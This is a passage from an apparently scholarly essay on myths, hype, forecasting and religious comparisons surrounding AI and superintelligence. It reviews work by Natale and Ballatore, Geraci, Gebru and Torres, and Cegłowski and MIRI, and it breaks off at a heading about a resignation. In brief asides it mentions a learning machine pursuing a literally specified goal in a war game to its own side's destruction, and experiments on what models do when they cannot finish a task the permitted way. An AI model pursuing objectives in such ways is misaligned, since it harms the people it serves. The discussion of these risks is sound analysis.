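The third pattern was dispute. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as the brain, built from the vacuum tubes of the day, would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it. Natale and Ballatore found sceptics throughout the period, although historians often describe two decades of optimism followed by disillusion in the 1970s. They argue that the sceptics helped keep the myth alive, because a quarrel attracts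 attention. They compare this with parapsychology, where believers and debunkers depend on each other for an audience. *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) extends the argument to the field's later failures and revivals. The argument resembles Suchman's worry that people who attack AI in general help sustain the category.

The study's strongest result is against Martin, since the magazines show researchers making the grand comparisons themselves. The claim about sceptics is harder to test. If both enthusiasm and criticism sustain a myth, it is unclear what would end it. Comparing AI with technologies that people argued over fiercely and then forgot would help test this. Articles about jet travel or nuclear power in the same magazines may also have been full of forecasts.

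The patterns also don't separate good forecasts from bad ones. Glanville's confidence looks like hype, but by 1984 computers were coordinating traffic lights in a number of large cities. Ridenour's calculation looks like sober criticism, and it was reasonable for vacuum tubes, but engineers soon replaced those with transistors. Both forecasts have to be judged by what happened to the machines, because the style of the writing doesn't show whether they were right.

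### Golems, spells and wishes

Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, collects much older stories from the speech and writing of AI researchers. Several concern the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi of Prague brings to life with a sacred word. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called the machine its modern counterpart in a 1964 book titled *God and Golem, Inc.*

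People at MIT told a story that two researchers, Joel Moses and Gerald Sussman, discovered that their grandfathers had each told them they were descended from the rabbi and taught them the spell to wake the golem. They wrote the spells down separately, and they matched. Marvin Minsky then came out of his office and said that his grandfather had told him the same thing, but he had not believed it. Musa Giuliano suspects the story is a joke or a legend.

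AI researchers have also described their field in terms of magic. Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs, called computing "the technology of enchantment" and hoped it would create a land of Faerie, with intelligent behaviour in every corner of the world. Drew McDermott, who complained about programs with names like "UNDERSTAND", thought his colleagues were so sure robots were coming that they tried to hasten their arrival "with magic incantations".

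In programming, as in casting a spell, a small slip in the wording can bring the wrong result. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it grants what people ask for instead of what they mean. In the horror story "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a couple wish for £200 and receive it because their son has died. Wiener expected machines that learn to be just as literal. If someone tells a machine to win a war game and defines victory in the conventional way, without including survival, the machine may win in a way that destroys their own side.

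Stuart Russell made the same argument 50 years later using the story of King Midas, and the argument doesn't depend on magic. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems take their objectives so literally, and the age of the story has no bearing on the answer.

Stories can also mislead. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots that had invented a secret language. Facebook's researchers had built the bots to negotiate with people, noticed them drifting away from ordinary English, and changed the rewards to keep them grammatical. Journalists had made a routine adjustment fit a familiar story. Yudkowsky has warned against using fiction as evidence, although he has used two science fiction novellas as examples of futures to avoid. Musa Giuliano distinguishes choosing a story to make a particular point from relying on whichever film comes to mind instead of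 thinking.

People seem to have revised the story of the golem to suit their worries about technology, which complicates the idea that fear of AI is simply an ancient fear in a new form. Brian Lancaster, who has written on Jewish mysticism, found that in the early versions the golem neither served people nor escaped their control. Those elements were added later, as attitudes to science changed, so in this case at least, the worries did not simply come from the old story. Musa Giuliano still thinks it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the possibility of machines more intelligent than people because the subject is so full of myth.

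### Visions with institutions behind them

Some visions of the future, unlike the story of the golem, are backed by laboratories and budgets. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, called these "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning visions of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that people share, institutions stabilise, and leaders perform in public. Their main examples were national nuclear programmes. The United States promoted "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea made nuclear energy part of its plan for national development. Such an imaginary includes both a view of how people ought to live and a forecast of what engineers will be able to build.

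Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to companies by comparing two essays from 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September, is about 1,000 words long. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is about ten times that length. Barkett finds the same four moves in both, although Altman writes in short, confident sentences while Amodei qualifies his claims and discusses biology in detail.

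In the first move, which Barkett calls self-exemption, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The second move presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and now the Intelligence Age, as though AGI were not something people had chosen to fund. Both writers also acknowledge risks but keep the same conclusion. Finally, both portray their companies as indispensable to the future they describe, rather than as businesses with investors and rivals.

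The second move deserves suspicion, because it is easy to choose historical milestones that make the next stage seem due. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has pointed out that language appeared about 1,400 generations ago, writing 200, the printing press 20 and the computer two. Musa Giuliano retells a parody by the critic HP LaLancette, who mockingly concludes that the universe is accelerating towards the toilet brush. LaLancette's milestones are the Big Bang, the first life, the digestive tract and the sphincter, which also come at shorter and shorter intervals.

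Some of the evidence for the other moves is thinner. For Altman's self-exemption, Barkett relies on a sentence conceding that the story "will not be an entirely positive" one, which could equally be an example of admitting to risks. He also calls Amodei's estimate that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years a "rhetorical anchor", since no model produced it. That may be so, but the estimate can still be tested, because biologists can check whether progress speeds up tenfold.

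Barkett concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write like this, because rivals would otherwise have good reason to sound different. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may also contribute, and two essays are too few to tell these causes apart. Looking at optimists who do not run such companies would help. Kurzweil was already counting generations in 1990, long before anyone had founded a company to build AGI, so counting generations, at least, does not depend on running one.

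Barkett objects to private companies deciding what the future should look like when no one can hold them to account. He says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI, and his objection would stand even if all their predictions came true. He has no evidence of how readers responded to the essays.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades if the product disappoints. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nothing in the present can easily disprove them. Belsunces Gonçalves examines company documents, interviews, manifestos and blog posts by people such as Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Marc Andreessen, and sorts the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: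 what it means, what it is for, when it will come and what it will be worth. Five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

In this account, the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps the people making promises about it. OpenAI has described AGI as something that will benefit all of humanity, but it reportedly also agreed with Microsoft on a definition that depended on making $100 billion in profits. A company that fails by one of these standards can still claim progress by another. This is a fair criticism of the term, and one reason forecasts should name particular tasks.

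The argument goes wrong when Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The paper cites researchers who think present methods cannot produce AGI and others who think present models already amount to it, but does not examine which are right. It therefore assumes that AGI is infeasible, which is the claim that most needs support, and gives up the neutrality that Mosco's definition was meant to protect.

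The paper also treats the finding that language models improve predictably with size, and ChatGPT's later success, as events that blurred the line between fiction and fact. Both certainly made people more inclined to believe in AGI. But the finding is based on measurements, so it is also a reason to expect further improvement, and the paper lists it only as a cause of belief.

Some of the promises are easier to check than the theory suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Altman's September 2024 forecast of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" is looser, but that period will also end, probably in the 2030s. People will be able to see whether these forecasts failed, provided they hold the forecasters to what they meant by the terms at the time.

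### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Predictions about the future can also change what happens. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. Executives announce that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future is apparently being built there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other approaches to AI are then left without enough resources. O'Sullivan argues that the future comes to match the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources", not because it was accurate.

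He gives examples of what might have developed instead. Communities could run small models on little power. In Canada and New Zealand, Indigenous organisations have written rules that make data projects accountable to the people the data describe. Elsewhere, local groups use modest systems to support healthcare and farming.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is in trouble, and the bank fails because they withdraw their savings. Belief is enough to cause the failure because a bank's survival depends on what its depositors do. Superintelligence depends on what investors and engineers do, but also on whether their methods work.

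Moore's law is a closer comparison. Chipmakers planned around the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and each expected its suppliers and rivals to keep up, which helped make the forecast true. But their plans succeeded only because transistors that small were physically possible. Japan's Fifth Generation project was a government-backed, ten-year plan of the 1980s to build intelligent machines. It had a confident vision and prompted similar programmes in the United States and Britain, but Natale and Ballatore note that all of them failed.

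This raises a difficulty for O'Sullivan, who also complains that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century, and that the date keeps slipping. If the prophecy is self-fulfilling, he needs to explain why it has taken so long. He could reply that it began to work only when investors committed enormous sums. But the size of the investment does not explain why engineers got so much more for their money than the builders of the Fifth Generation did, which has to be explained by looking at the methods.

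The essay also gives no figures to support its claim that other kinds of AI are being starved of resources. Total spending on AI has grown so much that a field can receive a smaller share and still have more money than before. Large companies also do some of the work O'Sullivan thinks is neglected, such as making AI systems explainable. His point about people is more persuasive, since a researcher who spends five years enlarging language models cannot spend those years on a crop disease program. Records of where new PhDs go and what public funders pay for would show how large the effect is.

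If he is right, and belief in superintelligence attracts enough money and talent that somebody builds it, the belief would have been true. Its social origins would explain how the machine came to exist, but would not make the machine safer or less capable. The self-fulfilling prophecy would be another reason to accept the equivalence and extension premises.

What the argument does undermine is the idea that superintelligence will come whatever people decide. Chalmers never held that idea, but some executives talk as though they do, and it discourages the public from trying to stop or redirect the work. Other predictions have the opposite purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe in the hope that people will believe them and not build a superintelligence. (Whether such warnings in practice help the companies is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

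### Failed promises and slow forecasts

Jaron Lanier thought the myth of AI harmed AI research. In his view, it leads researchers to promise too much, and when they fail to deliver, funding collapses in what the field calls an "AI winter". One winter came in the early 1970s, after the optimism that Natale and Ballatore documented, and another followed the expert systems of the 1980s. Natale and Ballatore accept this pattern as a description of research funding but not of belief in AI, because doubters and believers argued in both good years and bad.

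Many people also conclude from the AI winters that, because the field has been overhyped before, we should expect current forecasts to be overhyped too. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, had encountered this view. It was a reasonable starting assumption, but later results can overturn it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts for the period since early 2025. The general public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

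In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He also estimated what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and his estimates, like those of others, proved too low.

Other assessments of forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, but their forecast for Cybench, which measures hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. The typical forecaster in the survey therefore did well over a single year, at least on tests of this kind.

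Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They calculated that at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the same advance would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

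Famous predictions have done even worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the most prominent ones, and by August 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. This record conflicts with Todd less than it seems to, because a tracker that checks deadlines counts a forecast as wrong even if the event happens a few months later. But a short delay can't account for all four, since one forecast said radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and hospitals still employ them.

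These results count against Lanier's explanation as applied to the present, since most forecasters predicted less progress than occurred. They don't show that superintelligence is near, because they cover only eighteen months and the tests measure particular skills.

The evidence also bears on how far the myth has spread. The public was among the groups that most underestimated AI, which is not what one might expect if superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination", as O'Sullivan writes. People may enjoy or fear a story about thinking machines without expecting such machines soon. A close reading of executives' essays cannot provide this kind of evidence about audiences.

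An AI winter could still come. Funding depends on whether investors earn enough to justify their spending, and they can lose money on a technology that works. Many of the British investors who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost money, although thousands of miles of the track they paid for went into use.

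## The comparison with religion

Some critics compare superintelligence to religious myth. In September 2026, Bender and colleagues described a subculture in the AI industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". The comparison can mean that hopes for thinking machines came from Christianity, or that the expectation of superintelligence has the same elements as older expectations of the end of the world. It can also mean that the belief serves some of the social functions of a religion, such as giving people a purpose or getting them to labour for someone else's benefit. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a political party can give its members a purpose without predicting the end of the world.

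### Hopes inherited from Christianity

In the 1997 book *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble argued that modern technology inherited a religious hope. According to Noble, some medieval monks came to see the useful crafts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. In 1620 Francis Bacon wrote that people had lost both their innocence and their power over nature in the Fall, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. Noble followed this hope into the twentieth century, through nuclear weapons, space flight and genetic engineering to AI, where some researchers wanted to free the mind from the body. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a book by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, also traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology.

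Noble's history covers so much technology that it shows little about AI in particular. The crew of Apollo 8 read aloud from Genesis while orbiting the Moon on Christmas Eve 1968. If religious hopes lay behind rockets as well as thinking machines, such hopes are not a sign that a technology will fail, because the rockets worked.

Descent from religion is also hard to prove, because people can wish not to die without having influenced each other. A historian has to show who read whom. For Hans Moravec, a roboticist who is central to Geraci's work, the nearest influence was science fiction. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci names Arthur C. Clarke as an influence and notes that Moravec first published his argument in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. Science fiction writers may have taken their themes from Christianity, but that indirect influence is harder to check.

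### The parts of an apocalypse

Geraci is better known for his work on structure. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found these elements in popular books by Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, along with a promise to raise the dead and a conviction that all of this must happen.

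| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Bodies make people slow to learn and quick to forget, and then die; Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death |
| A new world | God sets up a kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and spread until the universe itself thinks |
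| New bodies | People receive glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines; in virtual surroundings, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine" |
| Resurrection | The dead rise | Powerful computers simulate dead people so closely that the copies count as them |
| Certainty | The end is near and part of God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress in computing make it inevitable within decades |

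The match is close, but Geraci uses these same books to define what he calls Apocalyptic AI, so they should be expected to fit it best. Other authors he discusses fit less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and the AI writer David Levy does not make clear whether people will upload their minds.

The ancient texts also describe a moral struggle that the modern ones lack. In the Book of Revelation, God defeats evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil seek to overcome poor memory and short lives. Nearly all the modern authors reject the Jewish and Christian God. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found that people who promise such a posthuman future are at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

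Geraci's comparison fits the argument for superintelligence even less well. None of the argument's six premises involves uploading minds or raising the dead. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds the machine, everyone will die, including those who believed the warning, and they predict no heavenly kingdom afterward. The comparison fits the hope of immortality much better, and writers still use it for that. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites it when describing a dream, now promoted by the successors of Moravec and Kurzweil, that technology will fix the world and free the mind from the body.

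Geraci's examples from Japan come closer to showing that religion shapes what people expect of machines. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some people prayed to it. When Japanese factories began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects, so a robot can be sacred without being part of an apocalypse. People's expectations of robots would probably vary less with local religion if they were based only on technical evidence.

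The contrast may have weakened since. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. But one investor's view is weak evidence about Japanese culture, and Son, who studied at Berkeley, may have picked up the idea from Americans.

### Tweets about a generous algorithm

Some religious language about computers has nothing to do with the end of the world. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) studied 181 tweets that used the title phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019. In the most popular one, from March 2018, the Twitter executive Keith Coleman reported hearing the phrase from a driver for the ride company Lyft who was having a good day. Lyft's software assigns drivers their jobs, and the drivers cannot see how it chooses.

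Singler sorted the tweets by hand into seven types. The largest group, with 54 tweets, used the phrase in a general way. Another 33 were about luck in gig work such as driving, 31 were about how well the user's own posts were doing, and 19 were about recommendations from services such as Spotify. Fifteen had explicitly religious elements, seven were negative and three referred to science fiction. The remaining 19 belonged to two types at once. If those are included, 26 of the 181 tweets, or about one in seven, had explicitly religious elements, such as a remark that computer monitors are the new altars. Only seven tweets from the same period said "cursed by the algorithm".

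Singler also looked at how people thought someone could win the algorithm's favour. Their answers included money, luck, prayer and virtue, and one user suspected a deal with the devil. Most of these are familiar ways of dealing with gods. The first tweet in the collection predicted that a chewing gum brand would be blessed on Facebook because it could pay.

Singler acknowledges that the phrase was rare by Twitter's standards, that the tweets do not establish a growing trend, and that it would take a much larger study to show whether they influence how people talk offline. Many of the tweets are jokes, but Singler argues that jokes can matter because online parody has helped some new religious movements gain recognition.

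Most of the tweets have a simpler explanation, since people often call themselves blessed when they find a good parking space, without meaning much by it. The tweets do show people treating a system they cannot inspect as if it could grant favours, much as Waytz and colleagues' participants attributed beliefs to their unreliable computers. But these algorithms recommend songs and assign taxi rides, so the study provides little evidence about why people expect superintelligence.

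### Priests and pyramids

Lanier thinks the important resemblance is in who benefits. He thinks that technically minded people rejected traditional religion, looked for something more scientific, and then re-created the old superstitions. They expect an end of days and a being with supreme power, which people can perhaps influence but must hold in awe. In the past, Lanier says, priests had people work for a god when the work benefited the priests. Likewise, the owners of the biggest computers can tell translators, and everyone else whose work the owners use, that their work is helping the AI.

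Lanier objects to a story that makes a business look like a being. His criticism does not extend to the algorithms, which he finds fascinating, or to many of the believers, whom he likes. He says he likes many religious people too, and adds, "We have a cool Pope now."

The owners can exploit people whether or not the being exists. Priests could have exploited the builders of a pyramid even if their god was real, and mill owners underpaid their workers without appealing to a god. To show that the religious element matters, Lanier would need evidence that people accept worse terms because of it. Researchers could offer people the same small payment for their writing, and tell some that a company wants it and others that an AI needs it to learn. If the second group accepted more often, that would support Lanier's claim.

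### From eugenics to AGI

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a different genealogy in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermists believe that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies drive the race to build AGI and are rooted in eugenics.

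Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the steps from eugenics to the seven TESCREAL ideologies. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and aimed to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists, including the biologist Julian Huxley, then developed transhumanism. Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. A second wave of eugenics arrived in the 1990s, when advances in biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the other six ideologies to transhumanism and find many of the same people in several of them. They also find some of the old prejudices of eugenics, including a preoccupation with IQ.

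Gebru and Torres describe beliefs about AGI as eschatology, the part of theology concerned with the last things. According to these beliefs, AGI will bring paradise if it shares human values and doom if it does not. Gebru and Torres describe the goal as "a superior being akin to a machine-god".

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label "TESCREAL" refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. An outsider may notice this more easily than they do, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting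 to settle other planets.

Torres has also described TESCREALism as a secular religion, invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a religion, "I'm all for religion". Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because a person who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

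Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views. Individual counterexamples therefore do not refute their claim, but Gebru and Torres still have to explain how an ideology can drive people who do not share it. The most plausible answer is money. They say sympathetic billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these causes, and an engineer does not have to share a funder's beliefs to take the job.

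AGI's descent from eugenics is more relevant to questions of value than to whether AGI is possible. Galton helped to invent both eugenics and the correlation coefficient. Their shared history did not discredit the coefficient in MacKenzie's history of statistics, and descent from eugenics does not show that AGI is impossible either. But while statisticians can check whether a correlation is accurate, they cannot measure which people count as improved, so the prejudices of whoever first drew up that standard may survive unnoticed.

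Gebru and Torres's best argument against building AGI does not depend on the origins of transhumanism. According to Jaiswal, they argue that engineers cannot design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should and should not do.

The science writer Adam Becker covers many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Farrell's review, the book begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality and something better than a mansion with robot servants for everyone. Becker describes a vision of endless life in space with unlimited energy, and thinks its believers are terribly wrong. He argues that people have physical limits, and that accepting them means facing political problems the believers would rather wish away.

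Farrell admires the book and compares AI's visionaries with the alchemists who won the support of the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II. But he notes that Becker says little about AI that already works, such as programs that simulate how proteins fold. That is reasonable for a book about an idea, but it means the book cannot settle how far the technology will go. Physical limits weaken the argument for superintelligence less than they weaken the dream of endless growth, because an intelligence explosion could stop and still leave machines far more capable than people.

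### Judging an argument by the company it keeps

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems ironclad. Someone who takes the "inside view" judges their arguments on the merits, while someone who takes the "outside view" notices that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and decides that they are a cult anyway.

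Cegłowski thinks the idea of superintelligence fails on both the inside and the outside view. One of his inside arguments is that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. On the outside view, he calls the belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, its god is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either kind or the Devil, and its believers have no time to lose and need money. They have four routes to immortality: medicine that keeps the body young, brain scans, reconstruction from other people's memories, and backup copies if the world turns out to be a simulation.

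His best reason for relying on the outside view comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. When he was young, Alexander read alternative histories by crackpots and found each one convincing, then read the rebuttals and found those convincing too. The histories contradicted one another, so they could not all be true. Alexander concluded that feeling convinced was a poor guide to what was true. A reader who cannot rely on that feeling has good reason to be unmoved by a clever argument for a strange conclusion.

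MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers the comparison with religion using the example of the Wright brothers. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to examine the arguments and results to see which can do it.

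MIRI also argues that a good objection should be harder to make against a truth than against a falsehood. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, calling them clowns works equally well against both, but showing that a claim leads to 0 = 1 works only against the second. By this standard, the outside view does badly with anything unprecedented. It would have led people to dismiss the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives.

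MIRI accepts that people should be more doubtful of an idea that looks cranky, but only until they have heard the arguments. After that, the arguments "screen off" the appearances: once you know how good an argument is, it no longer matters who is making it or what they wear. This is true only for people who can tell how good the argument is, and Alexander could not. Someone who cannot follow the case for an intelligence explosion has to go by appearances, but should then consider all of them. MIRI points out that Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected people in AI, were also concerned.

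Cegłowski opened his talk with an example that supports MIRI's position more than his own. In 1945, physicists preparing the first atomic test asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They lived in a remote compound and worried about the end of the world, but Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate. The physicists settled the question by analysing the nuclear reactions. The outside view would have given the same reassuring answer, but it would not have justified testing the bomb.

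Cegłowski's reply is that the physicists understood the laws they were using, whereas nobody understands minds nearly as well. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because people could not test it by experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again but quoted the line without those last four words. The technology has changed since the 2016 talk, and researchers can now watch what a model does when it cannot complete a task in the permitted way, although such experiments only partly show how a much more capable model would behave.

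### When origins count as evidence

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experiments, though the daydream itself was a bad reason to believe in it. Rejecting the ring because the idea came from a daydream would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

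Origins do matter when a belief depends on them. If a clock shows three and you then learn that it has stopped, you lose your reason for thinking it is three o'clock, but you haven't learned that it is some other time. Similarly, if growing up in a Christian culture would make people expect a technological end of days whatever computers could do, the number of people who expect one is not evidence for or against it.

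In 2010 Geraci thought that Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises deserved attention "whether or not they are plausible". Later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, he wrote that the promises' resemblance to religious prophecy is a reason to think immortal robot bodies and transcendent machines less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike a prophet with a dream, can point to measured progress, but he objects that exponential growth cannot last.

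A record of failed predictions is evidence against similar ones, but the record depends on which predictions one counts. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed so far, but predictions that a technology will change how nearly everyone lives have sometimes succeeded, as with industrialisation. The record is also a problematic guide to predictions that everyone will die, because anyone alive to check it will find that they have all failed so far.

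Geraci also thought in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer to reality than it had in the 1980s. Kurzweil was then leading a team at Google working on suggested replies to emails, and Geraci doubted that such software was a step towards godlike machines. AI models can now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Machine ability has therefore come a good deal closer to what Moravec envisioned, but uploading a mind is hardly any closer.

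A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a resemblance to religion should count against a belief. Suppose someone thinks a belief has a 30 per cent chance of being true, then learns that it has religion-like features. They estimate that such features would appear with probability 0.6 if the belief were true and 0.9 if it were false. Out of 1,000 such beliefs, 300 would be true, and 180 of those would have the features. The other 700 would be false, and 630 of those would have them. So 180 of the 810 beliefs with the features, or about 22 per cent, would be true. The resemblance lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent, which is useful evidence but far from a refutation.

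The estimate would fall to 3 per cent only if the features were about 14 times as likely to occur around a false belief as around a true one. Nobody has collected the data to show a ratio anywhere near that.

A critic might reply that there are many such features. MIRI counts 11 outside-view arguments in Cegłowski's talk, and if each were independent evidence as strong as the one in the example, together they would cut 30 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. But anyone who thinks a machine may soon transform the world will naturally believe that the stakes are enormous, feel that there is no time to lose and ask for money. Treating these as independent signs of error counts the same evidence several times.

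Some secular movements share these features. Cegłowski himself says that people under communism, which was officially atheist, heard the same promise of a perfect future as an excuse for present shortages. True warnings can have these features too. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton told an audience in San Francisco that environmentalism seemed to be "the religion of choice for urban atheists", with its own Eden, fall from grace and judgement day. His comparison fits about as well as Cegłowski's, but the planet has continued to warm, as climate scientists predicted.

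How believers respond to a failed prediction is probably a better sign. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up, but others decided the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. Some AI forecasters have done better. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, graded their own scenario and reported that it had predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

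MIRI also ended its reply to Cegłowski with five propositions, and said it would be much more sympathetic to his arguments if it gave up any of them. One is that machines improving themselves could double their abilities in a time closer to weeks than years. This may be wrong, but unlike a claim about heaven, it can be checked against measurements of how fast AI is improving.

### "Religion" as an insult

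Scholars of religion often dislike how others use the comparison. Singler objects to the idea that AI has simply filled a space left by God, because this idea treats religion as a kind of pathology that people develop out of need and ignores what else draws them to it, such as culture, desire and beauty. Singler also rejects the related story that backward believers gradually disappear as science advances. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* cites the religion scholar Robert Orsi, who describes human beings as "in relationship" with gods, angels and spirits. If such relationships are normal, finding them among programmers does not show that anything has gone wrong with those programmers.

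The insult works only on someone who already thinks religious beliefs are usually false. One argument for that view is that religions contradict one another, so they cannot all be right. Alexander reasoned the same way about the crackpot histories. But billions of people are religious, and they are unlikely to find a belief suspect because it resembles theirs. Critics who use "religion" as an insult also tend to mean only one kind. In Shinto, as Geraci describes it, rocks and rivers can be sacred, which is very different from the religion Cegłowski has in mind, with its all-powerful god and its deadline.

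Some believers would not find the comparison insulting. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written that people need a new religion, and Geraci praises the honesty of such statements. Singler describes the Turing Church, a transhumanist group whose co-founder Giulio Prisco hopes that people will find gods among the stars, build gods and become gods. Others resist the comparison. In 2002 the futurist Mitchell Howe answered questions about the "Sysop", an imagined AI that would run the world much as an operator runs a computer system. He denied that it would be a god, since it would not want worship and would take orders from mortals.

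## Do warnings about superintelligence serve the companies that build AI?

Critics who compare superintelligence with religion mostly want to explain why people believe in it. Others ask who profits from that belief. They argue that a company gains by warning that its product might one day kill everyone, because the warning makes the product seem extraordinarily powerful. Some of the companies whose leaders talk about extinction have become enormously valuable, and in September 2026 a resignation at one of them brought the argument to a huge audience.

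### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

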